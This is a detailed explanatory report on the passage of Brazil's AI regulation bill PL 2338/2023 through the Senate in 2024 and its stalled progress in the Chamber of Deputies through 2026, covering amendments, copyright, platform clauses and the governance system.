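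Defenders of the clauses pointed out that recommendation systems already influence what people see. Gomes had similarly warned on 3 December against algorithms that unduly filter public information. According to 1619 Education, removing recommendation from the high-risk category benefited YouTube, Google, X, TikTok and Meta. João Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, later set out the government's view in *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação*. He described information integrity as everyone's access to reliable and accurate information, and argued that strengthening it protects free expression.

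In the committee, Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party called the dispute artificial. He said the bill was about those who produce AI, not those who spread false news, and that someone who pays an AI system for an article should receive accurate information. This is a reasonable defence of Article 31, but not of the clause on recommendation systems, since their whole purpose is to distribute content.

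I find the outcome odd even from Rogério's point of view.

The criteria Gomes deleted included danger to free expression, which he had added only in November. That criterion would clearly have covered a platform that systematically hid one party's posts. The bill still required serious violations of information integrity to be reported, which left the problem he had complained about unresolved.

Rogério Carvalho, also of the Workers' Party, had proposed a narrower clause in Amendment 189, which would have covered services that distribute or amplify content on a large scale and attract children. Gomes rejected it because the bill already banned systems for producing child sexual abuse material. That ban does not cover the much larger range of legal content that a platform might push to children.

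### Workers, general-purpose AI and copyright

Gomes's written report had rejected every pending amendment on workers, but at the 28 November meeting he told the committee that he would add training programmes to the bill's guidelines on work, and credited Carvalho's efforts that week. He listed six amendments as partly accepted, including one from Lucas that would have deleted protections for workers. On 3 December he kept only Fabiano Contarato's amendment on training.

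Costa and Carvalho also wanted human review of automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Gomes refused, saying that the bill offered minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the policy. Costa replied that people who work through apps already lose their jobs without knowing why. These workers may still have had some protection, because Gomes had refused to remove employment from the high-risk list and Article 6 gave people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, though that right depended on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil supported the 28 November text despite what it called setbacks for workers' rights, and warned of pressure from powerful industries.

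Gomes made the main change to the rules for general-purpose AI in November. The June duties had applied to every developer, but he now reserved the additional duties for models with "systemic risk". The 3 December text defined this as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. The definition has no threshold for computing power or number of users, so a small laboratory could not easily tell whether it was covered. Mecias de Jesus, Lucas and Oliveira wanted to confine the duties to high-risk systems, but Gomes refused because he thought the systemic-risk criterion was enough. He accepted Vieira's proposal to include generative AI.

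The deletion of Article 31 on 5 December also affected these rules. Gomes described the article as being about information integrity, free expression and access to information, but in his report two days earlier he had said it also dealt with risks to fundamental rights and the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk would still have to provide technical documentation and intelligible instructions.

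In November, Gomes added authors' rights to the law's foundations. In December he accepted one copyright amendment from Efraim Filho in full and seven others in part. He said he wanted to balance the affected sectors without unduly restricting authors' rights, but did not explain which amendment had changed what. The number of accepted amendments is a poor guide to what changed, since copyright stayed in the bill even though one of the seven was Rogério's proposal to remove it entirely.

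Rogério said he agreed with protecting creators but wanted to do it through the Copyright Act, because two special laws could conflict. He offered to support an urgent separate bill, but the artists would have had to give up a text that was about to pass for one that did not yet exist. Randolfe Rodrigues read out the names of artists who had signed a letter supporting Gomes's report, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. Rogério said that the groups concerned had appealed to both Gomes and him, and that after talking to Gomes he had not insisted on his amendment in the committee. His account is unusually direct evidence that lobbying helped keep a provision in the bill.

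### The deal and the vote of 5 December

The committee was supposed to vote on 3 December. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) shows that staff added the new report to the agenda at 12:40, seven minutes before the meeting's listed start time. The meeting did not go ahead. According to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*, government and opposition senators had objected to two points in the report, and Gomes gave both sides 48 hours to respond.

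Neither side published the terms of their agreement, but the speeches of 5 December, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), make its outline fairly clear. The opposition got the remaining platform deletions and Article 77. The government's allies let the report pass with those changes, and Randolfe Rodrigues announced that they would contest Amendments 153 and 157 on the Senate floor. The copyright provisions stayed in the text, and Rogério also saved his objection for the floor. Carvalho described a broad agreement to vote in the committee and debate the remaining differences later.

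It was therefore mainly an agreement to hold the vote. The government had good reason to accept it because, according to Chico Rodrigues, Lula's administration needed to deliver the approved bill that day. Both sides also knew the Chamber of Deputies could change the text.

Gomes thanked supporters including the banks' federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, broadcasters, artists and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He said CNI had indicated that it agreed with the text. Viana then called a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without a roll call, so there is no record of how each senator voted. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records that Pontes was absent. The committee also approved requests from Randolfe Rodrigues and Carvalho to send the bill to the floor under urgent procedure.

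## The Senate vote and the bill's course in the Chamber of Deputies

The full Senate dealt with the bill within five days of the committee vote. Senators approved urgent procedure on 5 December, postponed the debate that day and returned to it on 10 December. In that time, they filed 45 amendments to the committee's substitute, according to the Senate's docket. Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of his own, and Gomes, now also the floor rapporteur, recommended rejecting the other 31.

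When the Senate approves a substitute, the remaining amendments lapse unless a party has requested a separate vote on one of them. The Liberal Party (PL) requested a vote on an amendment by its leader, Carlos Portinho, the Workers' Party on one by Rogério Carvalho and others, and the Progressives (PP) on one by Amin. None of these requests was still pending when the vote came, so the Senate did not vote separately on any amendment. It passed the substitute by symbolic vote, changing only some wording in Article 44. Senate procedure required a supplementary round because the text was a substitute, but nobody proposed changes and the round ended without another vote.

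Four senators recorded their opposition: Cleitinho and Hamilton Mourão of Republicanos, Eduardo Girão of Novo, and Magno Malta of the PL, Gomes's own party. Congresso em Foco named all of them except Malta in its report on the session. It also quoted Gomes as saying his text was neither of the left nor of the right but "of humanity".

On the day of the vote, five party and bloc leaders asked for a special session to debate the bill first. They included Girão, Portinho and Jorge Kajuru, whose party, the PSB, was in Lula's coalition, so the request did not come only from the opposition. The Senate voted without holding the session.

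### The rejected amendments

Amin filed 30 of the 45 amendments. In July he had told the committee that he would wait to see the final text, and he evidently disliked much of it. His proposals would have

- deleted the whole chapter on the rights of people affected by AI,
- required human oversight, diligence and auditability only for high-risk systems,
- stopped authorities from adding the bill's penalties to others, and
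- exempted systems that companies use internally or as intermediate components.

Amin conceded little by withdrawing 14 amendments, because he filed nine new ones the same day. Several made similar proposals, including the deletion of Articles 5 to 11, the rights chapter. This was the most far-reaching proposal before the floor, because those rights were the core of Pacheco's original bill. The Progressives instead asked for a separate vote on amendment 239, which would have deleted Article 47 and rewritten the opening of Article 15, which governs how regulators identify further high-risk uses.

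Carvalho's Amendment 243, on children and adolescents, had the broadest support. Its 14 signatories ranged from Workers' Party senators to Damares Alves, who had been a minister under Bolsonaro, and Malta, who opposed the bill. Alessandro Vieira and Alves each filed another amendment on protecting children. Gomes had already rejected Carvalho's narrower proposal on platforms that attract children, and he recommended rejecting all three amendments as well. Instituto Alana's main request, made in May for a long article on children, therefore failed at the last stage in the Senate.

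Senators had postponed the disputes over the platform clauses and copyright from the committee to the floor, but there was little debate over either there. Humberto Costa filed an amendment on information integrity, one of the platform issues, but the Workers' Party used its request for a separate vote on the children's amendment instead. Marcos Rogério filed no floor amendment on copyright. The agreement of 5 December therefore held on both subjects, whether or not the party leaders had explicitly extended it to the floor.

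### Reactions to the approved text

Artists had good reason to be satisfied, because the Senate kept the copyright chapter. Congresso em Foco reported that a group led by the businesswoman Paula Lavigne had met Senate President Pacheco and Randolfe Rodrigues to defend copyright. The chapter was already in the committee's text, so it is hard to say what difference the meeting made. However, the approved text delayed the copyright rules by 180 days, whereas Gomes had proposed in July that they apply immediately.

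*Senado aprova Projeto de Lei que regulamenta uso de IA no Brasil* (2024), a briefing for companies by the law firm Loeser e Hadad Advogados, gives that timetable. The bans and the rules for general-purpose and generative AI would also apply after 180 days. Most of the law would take effect after two years, but the provisions on the regulators' organisation and powers would apply immediately, except for those on sanctions. A developer of a large model would thus have six months to comply, compared with two years for a hospital using a high-risk diagnostic system.

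The firm told its clients that they would have to classify their systems by risk. That advice is stricter than Article 12, which only encourages a preliminary assessment, but it is still sound in practice, because a company must classify a system to know whether it needs an algorithmic impact assessment. The firm also called the sanctions severe. A fine of 50 million reais, then roughly 8 million US dollars, could ruin a Brazilian start-up, but a global technology company could easily pay it.

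Digital-rights organisations generally treated the text as worth improving. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted the preliminary assessment to be compulsory again. Data Privacy Brasil's (2025) drafting proposals for the Chamber covered fundamental rights, risk categories, impact assessments, good practice and the use of AI by public bodies, but gave by far the most space to the SIA, the governance system. This emphasis makes sense because Gomes's text left many details to regulation, and the rights in it depend on who writes and enforces those rules.

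The business press was more hostile. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued that if the Chamber kept the Senate's text, a law meant to provide predictability could create uncertainty instead. The criticism has some force for general-purpose AI, where developers would have to determine for themselves whether their model posed a "systemic risk". It is weaker for high-risk uses, because the bill lists most of them. The article also described the Senate's approval as unanimous, although four senators were recorded as opposing it.

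### The special committee of 2025

The Senate sent the text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after approving it. It had archived PL 21/2020, the Chamber's own AI bill, so the deputies had only the Senate's version to work from.

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro of Paraíba became its rapporteur, responsible for drafting the Chamber's report. He belongs to Amin's party, the Progressives, which had wanted to rewrite Article 15, but his membership does not commit him to Amin's amendments.

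Some of the first requests for hearings concerned the burden on business. The first on a list published by Capital Digital (2025) was to discuss how regulation would affect competitiveness and innovation, and its proposed guests were the industry confederation CNI, the Brazilian AI association, the Central Bank, the OECD and the export agency ApexBrasil. The second concerned the difficulties companies would face in meeting the bill's technical and legal duties. Gomes had told the Senate committee in December that CNI agreed with his text. The invitation gave CNI another chance to argue for changes, though it does not show that the confederation had changed its mind.

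The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reviewed them and found support for a Brazilian approach distinct from both American self-regulation and a more centralised European model. It also reported that speakers saw regulation and innovation as complementary. The organisation campaigns for regulation, so its account of the common ground deserves some caution. Still, the approach it described resembles the division of work between regulators that Gomes had defended since April 2024.

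The hearings reopened debate on Gomes's choices but settled none of them. Ribeiro had still not finished his report in June 2026, so the Senate's versions of the copyright payment rules and the high-risk list were the only ones either house had approved.

### The legal objection to the SIA

Another problem with the SIA was who had introduced the bill. Under Article 61 of Brazil's Constitution, only the president may introduce bills that create ministries and other federal administrative bodies. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to laws that change the structure or powers of existing bodies, and has held that the president's signature does not cure a violation.

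PL 2338, which a senator introduced, makes the data protection authority (ANPD) the coordinator of the SIA and gives it power to issue rules and punish companies. This exposes the bill to the objection that such provisions must be proposed by the president. Pacheco's original version was less exposed because it named no authority. The government had wanted the ANPD in this role, but its support does not change the fact that the bill came from a senator.

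The Senate's text would give the ANPD a role that it does not have under data protection law, because it would also cover AI that processes no personal data, such as software that controls a power grid. Defenders of the text could argue that the bill extends an existing task without changing the structure of the state, since many AI systems process personal data and the ANPD already supervises them. That argument holds only for systems that process such data, such as those used for credit scoring.

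In December 2025, President Lula sent Congress his own bill, which *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress* (Baumert, 2025) identifies as Bill 6237/2025. It would establish the governance system through a law introduced by the president. That would remove the objection, which is probably one of the bill's purposes. Marques Junior (2025), a director of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, attached the bill to a request for a legal opinion on it from the institute's AI commission.

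The government kept the acronym SIA but put "development" before regulation and governance in the full name. Under Article 1 of its bill, the system is meant to coordinate both strategic action on AI and the use of powers to regulate, inspect and punish. The Senate's SIA was mainly a way of dividing regulatory work, so the new wording suggests a larger role for industrial policy.

The two bills depend on each other. If Congress passed only PL 2338, its bans and individual rights could stand, but a company fined by the ANPD would have a strong argument against the fine in court. If Congress passed only the government's bill, Brazil would have a system of AI regulators without most of the rules they are supposed to enforce.

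### The postponements of 2026

A vote seemed close in early June 2026. PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reported that Ribeiro defended what he called a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon. The phrase suggests a law that authorities can adapt as the technology changes. Gomes's text already partly allowed this by letting regulators add high-risk uses. On 7 June, Sobreira's *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (2026) listed AI among the main items in Congress that week.

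Two days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. His reasons were that Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the floor's agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

The talks matter because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own wording. Gomes's text is therefore the fallback wherever the houses disagree. Deputies who want to weaken the copyright chapter, for example, need senators to agree to reopen a compromise that the Senate reached with difficulty in 2024, and the Chamber's strongest alternative is not to vote on the bill.

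Ribeiro also tried to keep the bill from growing. Sobreira (2026) reported on 17 June, in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, that Ribeiro wanted Congress to prioritise a bill on incentives for data centres but would not put those incentives into the AI bill. That spared him a second negotiation, over tax and investment, while he was still negotiating the AI bill.

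By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections. Data protection, consumer and copyright law already apply to AI, so Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) overstated the result for companies by calling it a regulatory vacuum. The article also pointed to strict electoral court rules that applied immediately. Companies still do not know whether they will have to conduct impact assessments or pay for training data, and they may be designing systems now that will still be in use when the law takes effect.

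Ribeiro was still rapporteur on 25 August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported on his digital agenda during the election campaign. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. A separate bill on AI governance in the public sector, PL 846/2026, was also before Congress.

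As of early December 2026, Ribeiro has not presented a report and deputies have not voted on PL 2338. The Chamber has, however, finished voting on a separate bill on competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. If deputies do not vote on PL 2338 before then, the bill will survive under the Chamber's standing rules because it came from the Senate, but its special committee will be dissolved. The next legislature will have to set up a new committee or take the bill straight to the floor.
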